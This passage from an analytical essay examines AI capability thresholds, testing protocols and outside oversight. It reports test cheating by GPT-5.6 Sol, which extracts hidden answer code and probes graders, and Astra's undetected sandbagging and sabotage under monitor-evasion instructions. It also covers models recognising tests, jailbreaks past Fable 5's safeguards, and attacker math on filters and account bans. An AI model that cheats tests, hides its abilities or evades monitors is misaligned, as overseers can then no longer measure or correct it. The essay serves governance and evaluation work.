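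A dispute over any of these inputs is also a dispute over the threshold. A developer that wants a higher threshold can argue that terrorists are rare or incompetent, rather than that more deaths should be permitted. If the evidence about attackers is classified, an official may be unable to show the developer why the right figure is 30.

Safeguards also affect the result. If they deny the model's help to nine of the original ten groups, those nine still succeed 0.1% of the time, so the tenth could have a 2.1% chance of success before the total passed 0.03. The model could then make that group 21 times as likely to succeed. If the safeguards stop only five groups, the model could make each of the other five only five times as likely to succeed.

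Testers still can't directly observe a tripled chance of success, so the parties have to break the attack into stages. With five independent stages and a 25% chance of completing each, the overall chance is about 0.1%. A model could triple it by raising one stage from 25% to 75%, or by raising all five to about 31%. A threshold that requires a large improvement at a single stage would miss a model that helps a little at every stage. The paper suggests having different assessors estimate different stages, which would make it harder for a company to steer the overall estimate.

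The parties must also agree which paths to harm count toward a limit. If each path has its own limit, a developer could multiply its allowance by splitting one risk into several. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, but regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The parties must also agree what period the limit covers. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's budget cycle, but it could leave out harm from a weapon that takes several years to build.

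Borrowing a strict limit from another industry can make the calculation useless. According to a survey the paper cites, acceptable annual probabilities for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Even the loosest of these limits, one in a million, would allow each of the ten groups' chances to rise only from 0.1% to 0.10001%. No test could detect such a small change, so in practice any measurable help would cross the threshold.

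The main argument for the procedure is that it makes thresholds consistent. A developer that sets its biological and cyber thresholds by intuition may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. The procedure can also show that a threshold is too strict, since companies tend to think more about whether a harm is possible than about how likely it is. The main argument against the procedure is that the estimates are unreliable, and companies also have a reason to keep them low.

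Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds without determining them. They would even let a company keep a threshold that looks too lax given the estimates, if the capability is very useful or the estimates look unreliable. This is sensible for an honest company, but it would badly weaken an agreement, because estimates of AI risk always look unreliable. Negotiators would probably get more from the calculation by using it to find which input they disagree about.

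### What the developers wrote

Developers mostly based their thresholds on what a model can do and gave no probability of harm. The table compares their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, as METR collected them in December 2025. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives a novice "meaningful" help with a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention |
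| Anthropic (2025 policy) | CBRN-3: "significantly" helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons and use them | CBRN-4: "substantially" improves what a moderately resourced state programme can develop |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at "severe scale", compared with having no generative AI | None |

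Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. The new one separates known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2).

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to the procedure because it refers to expected harm, which combines probability with severity. But the company doesn't say how much harm counts as severe or how much extra harm is too much, so outsiders can't complete the calculation.

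The thresholds for AI research differ more. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. One of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when a generational improvement in models, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. If a company were short of chips, a model could do a junior researcher's whole job without speeding up progress much, so it could cross Anthropic's threshold and stay below OpenAI's. Nobody can confirm that OpenAI's threshold has been reached until the several months have passed, and the company may have trained another model by then.

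Even identical labels can mean different things. Microsoft's "critical" level includes making it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon, which is much closer to OpenAI's "High" level than to OpenAI's "Critical" level. An oversight body that asked every developer to report its critical models would get reports about models with different abilities.

Several ordinary words leave room for argument:

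- **Novice.** OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example of a basic background was an undergraduate science or engineering degree. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as its example of a medium-skilled person. A model that helps graduates but not school-leavers would therefore be over some of these lines and under others.
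- **Significantly.** If 8% of people complete a task without a model and 12% complete it with one, a developer can report a rise of four percentage points and an official can report a rise of half. Both are correct. Koessler and colleagues recommend absolute terms, since the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.
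- **Reliably.** Meta's framework gives as an example the ability to "reliably" complete complex hacking challenges at the level of a professional. A model that succeeds 40% of the time sounds unreliable, but an attacker who can try five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the chance stays at 40%.

Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. That is a fair point, but a company can also use the flexibility to avoid an inconvenient result. Numerical thresholds can cause problems for the developer, as xAI found. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, in August 2025, left them out.

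The parties could keep the adjectives and attach agreed examples that fall above and below the threshold, such as descriptions of one trial result that would count as significant help and one that would not. This would also help signatories of the EU's code, which requires "measurable" tiers.

### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried to measure how much these documents commit a company to. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each score is one of seven values from 0% to 100%, with a supporting quotation and a written reason. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then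 two more checked all the scores for consistency.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Describing capability thresholds in words | 50% | 50% | 25% | Not given |

Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 54%.

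Of the twelve companies, only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored at least 10% on stating a permitted risk level, and none stated a level that combined probability with severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but doesn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. Without that probability, capability thresholds can't be derived from the permitted risk.

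Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for explaining how its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk acceptable, and OpenAI and Meta each scored 25%. Ten companies scored 10% or less for tracking outside conditions, such as what attackers can do. In the invented example, most developers would therefore not notice if the number of attempts rose from 10 to 30.

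There are good objections to such scoring. The study marks companies on their documents, so a careful company that publishes little does worse than a careless one that writes well. It also checks whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could set a very high capability threshold and still get a good mark for having one. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge both problems and admit that the boundary between 25% and 50% is a matter of judgement.

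The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, which come from an earlier framework that SaferAI's staff helped write. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, a connection the study discloses. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic's marks are for its 2025 policy, so they are of little use for judging the one that replaced it.

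The ranking is weak evidence of how the companies differ, especially the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The finding that no company states a probability is much more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the weights or the cutoff for 25%. A company that can't estimate a probability could still say how much risk it would accept, though critics can fairly argue that marking companies down for missing probabilities penalises them for not inventing numbers.

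### Acting on proof or on doubt

Even when a threshold is clear, a developer has to decide how to handle an ambiguous test result. It can wait until the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold, or act as soon as it can't rule that out.

Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an average of $500 million in harm from a model above the threshold. They are worth installing if the chance that the model is above it exceeds 10%. A developer that waits for 95% confidence would release many models without safeguards that were worth having. One that acts at 5% would sometimes overspend, but by much less. (These figures are hypothetical, and the comparison would reverse for expensive safeguards against a minor harm.)

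The choice also changes what a developer gains from testing. If a developer must add safeguards only when there is proof that a model has crossed the threshold, it benefits from weak tests, because they rarely prove anything. Requiring safeguards whenever there is doubt means the developer needs good tests to avoid them, but it may instead skip testing and accept the safeguards, leaving everyone ignorant of what the model can do. Because some doubt always remains, a body that used this rule without stating the level of confidence it required could also end up covering every model.

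In some cases, developers have already taken precautions without proof that a model had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' best score on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. When capabilities improve that quickly, a developer that waits for proof may have already replaced the model by the time it adds safeguards.

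### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical capability levels. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction.

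On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

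The doubt alone delayed research and increased the computation it required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, but that pause followed the Hugging Face break-in as well, so it can't be attributed to the Astra finding alone.

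On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. During this test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

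To avoid the Critical classification, OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, or that experts had set up the assessments. It deserves some credit for interpreting its own wording against its short-term interest, although announcing the first Critical model is also good advertising.

The case for release was less exact. OpenAI said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the test in its framework. When OpenAI tested prompts designed to bypass refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might have caught some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. There is no published minimum refusal rate for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had criticized OpenAI for not stating a required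 level of assurance and not working out its response to Critical abilities. The events of August largely support the second criticism, because OpenAI already had a model that needed stricter security rules while it was still defining them.

The safeguards also had to stop Astra from acting against its instructions. OpenAI set traps based on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack nearby systems when it couldn't solve its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But the *Safety overview* (2026), published when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, disclosed that monitors were worse at reading Astra's reasoning than its predecessor's. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and sometimes it also carried out sabotage undetected.

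These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But its reasoning was also less likely to contain incriminating information, which weakens the monitoring meant to catch alignment failures. The findings also strengthen the case for acting on doubt with later models, because a low score is weaker evidence of low capability if a model can hide what it can do.

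OpenAI released Astra in stages. The public got a version with strict limits on cyber work, while a small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, with a wider group of defenders to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company used a similar approach in November for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical and released to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

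Oversight bodies had a small formal role in this process. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra. Its announcements of 1 and 3 September name no public body that approved the designation, the safeguards or the release. Fortune (2026) accurately calls the framework an internal policy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. That committee is further from the product teams but still part of the same organisation.

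OpenAI therefore wrote the threshold, ran the tests it cited, and decided both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough. An oversight body would probably have struggled to contest the designation because it was cautious. The body could have contested the release more effectively by asking what refusal rate OpenAI would have considered too low.

OpenAI has since called for all the leading developers to share the same thresholds. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* described the proposal around the start of December. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as acting on doubt does.

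OpenAI's suggested yardstick is a weaker idea: track progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Perplexity is easier to compare across models than hacking skill, but it is less directly related to any particular harm. The parties would still need a risk model to estimate how a given improvement would help attackers. For the initial threshold, developers would first have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than the model before it.

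## Agreeing the tests and the pass criteria

OpenAI released Astra without first publishing the refusal rate the model had to reach. Capability thresholds have the same weakness until the parties agree on a pass criterion and a protocol for how testers will run the test. These details get much less attention than the wording of a threshold, but in one 2026 evaluation, a single scoring choice changed the result more than twentyfold.

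### The terms of a test

A test agreement has to settle at least ten terms. The table is for tests of a dangerous ability, which a model passes by scoring low.

| Term | Choice that makes passing easier |
|---|---|
| Model version | An early checkpoint (a copy saved during training), with no new test when the developer updates it |
| Safeguards | Left on, so that a refusal looks like inability |
| Tools and budget | No hacking software, and a low cap on how much text the model may process |
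| Elicitation | One plain prompt per task, with no extra training and no expert help |
| Number of runs | Few, if a single success is enough to fail the model |
| Scoring | Credit only for finishing the whole task |
| Treatment of failures | Crashes, refusals and cheating all count as inability |
| Who runs the test | The developer, or a tester that it pays and can replace |
| Time allowed | A few days, which leaves no time to improve weak prompts |
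| Who may publish | Only the developer, which can hold back a bad result and try again |

In a test of safeguards, a model passes by scoring high, so the developer benefits when the testers attacking it are few, have little time and don't know how the filters work.

Testers learn most when they have two versions of the same model, one with safeguards and one without, because they can then distinguish what the model can do from what its safeguards allow. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards.

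Elicitation is probably the hardest term to write down, because there is always another prompt to try. The budget is easier to specify. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In one set of hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap understates what models can do. In its simulated network attacks, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and expects models would do better with more. It also finds that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a fixed cap probably hides more ability with each generation.

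At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a budget of 2.5 million tokens costs $25 per attempt and a budget of 100 million costs $1,000. A gang hoping for a $1 million ransom would pay either. A test with a low token cap is therefore a poor basis for clearing a model, though it is useful for tracking trends. Developers can fairly reply that a test run with unlimited money and a team of experts measures the experts' skill more than the model's. The parties could settle this by giving testers the same money, skills and time as the attacker described in the risk model behind the threshold.

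Time limits affect elicitation too. If access ends after 14 days, as some in the industry wanted for the US government's reviews, testers who discover on day 12 that their prompts were poor have little time to improve them.

The burden of proof also affects the number of runs. An honest developer benefits from extra runs if it must show that its model is below the threshold, but from few runs if the oversight body must show that the model has reached it.

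### Ten attempts on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulation called "The Last Ones", in which a model attacks a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 out of 10 attempts. The institute didn't use the result to clear or block the model, but a pass criterion for such a test would have to account for models that succeed in only some attempts.

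Suppose the parties had agreed that a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes the attack at least half the time. Three successes in ten attempts suggest a rate of 30%, which is below that threshold. But in only ten attempts, a model may do noticeably better or worse than its true rate. The highest plausible rate is about 65%, because at that rate three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The lowest is about 7%, because at that rate three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from 7% to 65%, and ten attempts are too few to tell whether the model's true rate is above or below 50%.

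With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for a model's success rate lies entirely above or below 50% only if the model succeeds 0, 1, 9 or 10 times. With thirty runs, a 30% success rate is just low enough, because nine successes give an interval of about 15% to 49%.

The institute later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for its success rate runs from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier checkpoint's. If two checkpoints both had a true rate of 45%, their scores would differ by three or more about one time in four, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of improvement. However, the newer checkpoint also completed the institute's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so the newer checkpoint was very probably better.

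If a model passed with fewer than five successes in ten, the first checkpoint would have passed and the second would have failed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic rolled out the newer checkpoint to partners, so a clearance based on the first test would not have applied to the model people were using. The AI Security Institute warns that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. An agreement could require a new test, or at least a short version of the old one, whenever the developer trains the model further.

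Counting completed steps gives more information than counting completed attacks. Mythos Preview finished 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16 without ever completing the attack. A criterion based on steps would have shown the danger growing before any model completed the attack. Partial completion matters because a skilled attacker who can do the last ten steps alone needs help only with the first 22. Developers could object that two-thirds of an attack does no harm, which is true if the attacker is unskilled.

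The simulation was also easier than a real attack. There were no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that it can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A developer would use this to argue that the score overstates the risk. An official could answer that the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. Both effects are real, and nobody knows which is larger.

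### False passes, false alarms and the margin

A test can wrongly clear a model that is above the threshold (a false pass) or wrongly fail one that is below it (a false alarm). The public bears most of the harm from a false pass, and the developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm.

Suppose again that the threshold is a 50% success rate. A model with a true success rate of 60% needs safeguards, and one with a true success rate of 40% doesn't.

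| Rule for clearing a model | 60% model passes (false pass) | 40% model fails (false alarm) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 successes in 10 runs | 17% | 37% |
| At most 2 successes in 10 runs | 1% | 83% |
| At most 24 successes in 50 runs | 6% | 10% |
| At most 22 successes in 50 runs | 2% | 23% |

The second and fourth rules include a safety margin, so models that score slightly below 50% fail. With only ten runs, the margin nearly eliminates false passes but also fails most harmless models. With fifty runs, a much smaller margin prevents almost as many false passes. A developer that finds a margin too strict should therefore offer to pay for more runs before asking for a looser cutoff. At $1,000 a run, forty more would cost $40,000, far less than delaying a major launch by a week would cost.

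Retakes weaken any of these rules. If the 60% model can take the first test three times with only trivial changes between attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises from 17% to 42%. The parties could count all the runs together unless the developer shows that it has materially changed the model.

If one test result is to cover a developer's next few models, the margin also has to allow for progress. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. A clearance that lasts six months would need a margin of about 1.7 times the measured length under the first estimate and about 2.4 times under the second. Mythos Preview and another 2026 model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. A developer would prefer the older estimate. Shortening the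 clearance to three months would reduce the dispute, because the margins would be about 1.3 and 1.6.

For safeguards, the parties usually care about failures that are rare in testing. Suppose testers send 300 forbidden requests and a filter stops them all. If the filter's true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 requests without a miss. A single miss in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

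This works only if the trials are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial, because a filter that detects the question will probably block all of them. An agreement should specify the total number of requests and how many different topics, languages and methods of attack they will cover.

If a filter has a 1% miss rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.99^100). To reduce that chance to 1%, developers would need a filter that misses only about one request in 10,000. Testers would need roughly 30,000 trials without a miss to confirm that rate, which software could run but human experts could not.

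Account bans can reduce an attacker's chance of success more than a slightly better filter can. If the developer closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker has only a 3% chance of success per account, but with 34 accounts his overall chance is back to what it was without bans. It makes sense for the parties to set the criterion for a whole campaign of attacks, and to test the filter, the bans and the identity checks together.

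### When a model cheats on the test

METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the tests are over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR reported that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

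GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to measure because it often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests for marking its work. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

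| How METR counts cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (those attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves six of 20 long tasks honestly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure (6 of 20), 50% if testers discard the cheating attempts (6 of 12) and 70% if cheating counts as success (14 of 20). For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, so the upper end of the interval exceeded five years of full-time work.

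If a developer and an oversight body had set a limit of 50 hours, the model would have passed comfortably under the standard method and failed badly if cheating counted as success. Stealing the answer doesn't show that a model can do the work, so counting it as success overstates the model's programming skill. The standard method counts it as failure, even though the model might have been able to do the work without cheating. As a result, a model that cheats more can look less capable and pass more easily. In a test of hacking ability, however, breaking into the test environment is fairly good evidence of that ability.

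METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because of the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on the developer's own numbers, and outside tests are supposed to avoid that reliance.

The parties could agree in advance that if cheating exceeds, say, 5% of attempts, testers will repair the environment and rerun the affected tasks. If there is no time for that, the criterion could count the cheating attempts in whichever way is least favourable to the developer. Developers will want some protection in return, because METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Both sides could therefore approve the instructions before testing starts. Testers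 could also report the cheating rate separately, since customers will want to know it.

### What outside testers can see, publish and stop

Even a well-designed test is of limited use if the developer controls who learns the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

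METR was unusually open about the terms of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and answered a questionnaire about risk. In exchange, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that this review was only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

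An informal understanding may be enough while the findings are reassuring, but it would be much harder to keep to if a finding threatened a launch. Brundage and colleagues propose a better term, under which a company can correct factual errors but can't influence the conclusions. They also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of checking the company's.

The UK institute gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how the institute also worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and its American counterpart in 2025 to strengthen safeguards. Such work helps developers find and fix weaknesses early, but a body that helped design a safeguard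 is less well placed to judge it.

At first, these arrangements let the institute publish quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only non-American government organisation with access to Mythos Preview, and that its findings appeared six days after Anthropic announced the model. By September the arrangements looked much less secure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute beforehand, which the Financial Times called a first for a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute said that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States, and that the institute still had "long-standing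 arrangements" with the major developers.

Later that month, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute. A US official claimed that this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Narayan announced that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

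The American centre, CAISI, has broader access on paper. According to NIST, CAISI's May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments and assessments after release, and allow evaluators from across government to take part. Their stated purposes include sharing information and encouraging voluntary product improvements. NIST's announcement lists no pass criteria or consequences for a bad result.

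Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June government officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop releasing its assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving CAISI's power, although oversight bodies tend to worry about developers blocking publication.

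The White House's unpublished framework is even less open. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part, according to CBS News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". OpenAI's customers can't find out what Astra scored or whether there was a pass mark.

None of these agreements is known to give the testers the power to delay a release. The UK institute isn't a regulator. CAISI has no statutory authority, according to the technology site TNW, and bills to give it permanent legal standing had not passed when Tom's Hardware published *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in May. Under the executive order, the government gets "up to" 30 days with a model, so a developer could offer only five.

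Releases have been delayed or interrupted either by a separate government power or by the developer's own decision. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June after the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In November Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This shows that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay without being forced to, but Amodei still decides what counts as satisfactory.

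A testing agreement could include a weaker measure than a veto. For example, the developer might promise to wait 14 days if a model fails the agreed criterion, while both sides examine the result and the safeguards. A developer that expected to pass would give up very little by signing, and the testers would know that a failure would lead to at least a delay.

### Replacing a test that no longer works

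A good test can become useless within months. Testers call a test saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, because it can no longer show which of them is more capable. The UK institute's set of hacking tasks was saturated by spring 2026. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five every time with the cap and the sixth every time without it. With no cap, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

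A saturated test can show that a model is above a threshold, but not by how much. Once every leading model exceeds the threshold, developers can fairly argue that the test is out of date, but they also have an interest in dropping it before a replacement exists. The institute is working on harder simulations with active defences, including monitoring and real-time responses to an attack. These would also address the complaint that the earlier simulations were unrealistically easy.

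A test can also give misleading results if models recognise it. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding its ability, but it could. Suppose a model could complete an attack 60% of the time, but recognises half of its runs as tests and deliberately fails those. It would succeed in 30% of runs on average. More runs would make that 30% estimate more precise without revealing the model's actual 60% success rate.

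METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, OpenAI would probably detect something worse. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The warning is sensible, but the argument covers only misbehaviour that leaves traces. When told to, Astra could already hide deliberate failures from OpenAI's monitors, so testers probably can't rely on traces for long.

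The agreement could require the developer to give testers the model's unedited reasoning, as OpenAI did for METR, and to disclose whether it had trained the model on that reasoning, which can teach a model to conceal its intentions. Testers could mix test tasks with ordinary work and compare the results. The agreement could also treat a low score as inconclusive if, in more than an agreed share of runs, the model's reasoning mentions being tested. METR adds that pre-release tests can't confirm that a model isn't learning to evade its monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

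In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov. But even secret questions become too easy as models improve, so the parties need a rule for replacing them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A test agreement could apply the same idea to tests. For example, the parties could agree that when two developers' models score above 90%, the oversight body has three months to introduce a harder test. In the meantime, any model that scored above 90% would count as over the threshold. This default would give developers a reason to help write the new test quickly, whereas without it they gain from every month of delay.

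When a harder test replaces an old one, the parties also need to decide how to convert the threshold. Suppose the threshold on the old test was 50%, and a model that scored 50% on it scores 20% on the new test. The equivalent threshold on the new test is about 20%. A developer could present keeping the threshold at 50% as continuity, but this would permit far more capable models than before. Testers could see how the scores correspond by running both tests on several older models, provided they still have access to those models and run each one often enough to get reliable scores.

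## Negotiating the release of a single model

If a government and a developer haven't agreed on a pass criterion before a model goes on sale, they may argue about its safeguards while the public is already using it. This happened in June 2026 with two models from Anthropic. Later that month, by contrast, OpenAI accepted limits on a new model before its public launch.

### From launch to suspension and back

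On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch.

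Within days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that researchers at several other companies had also done so, although Anthropic mentions only Amazon. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

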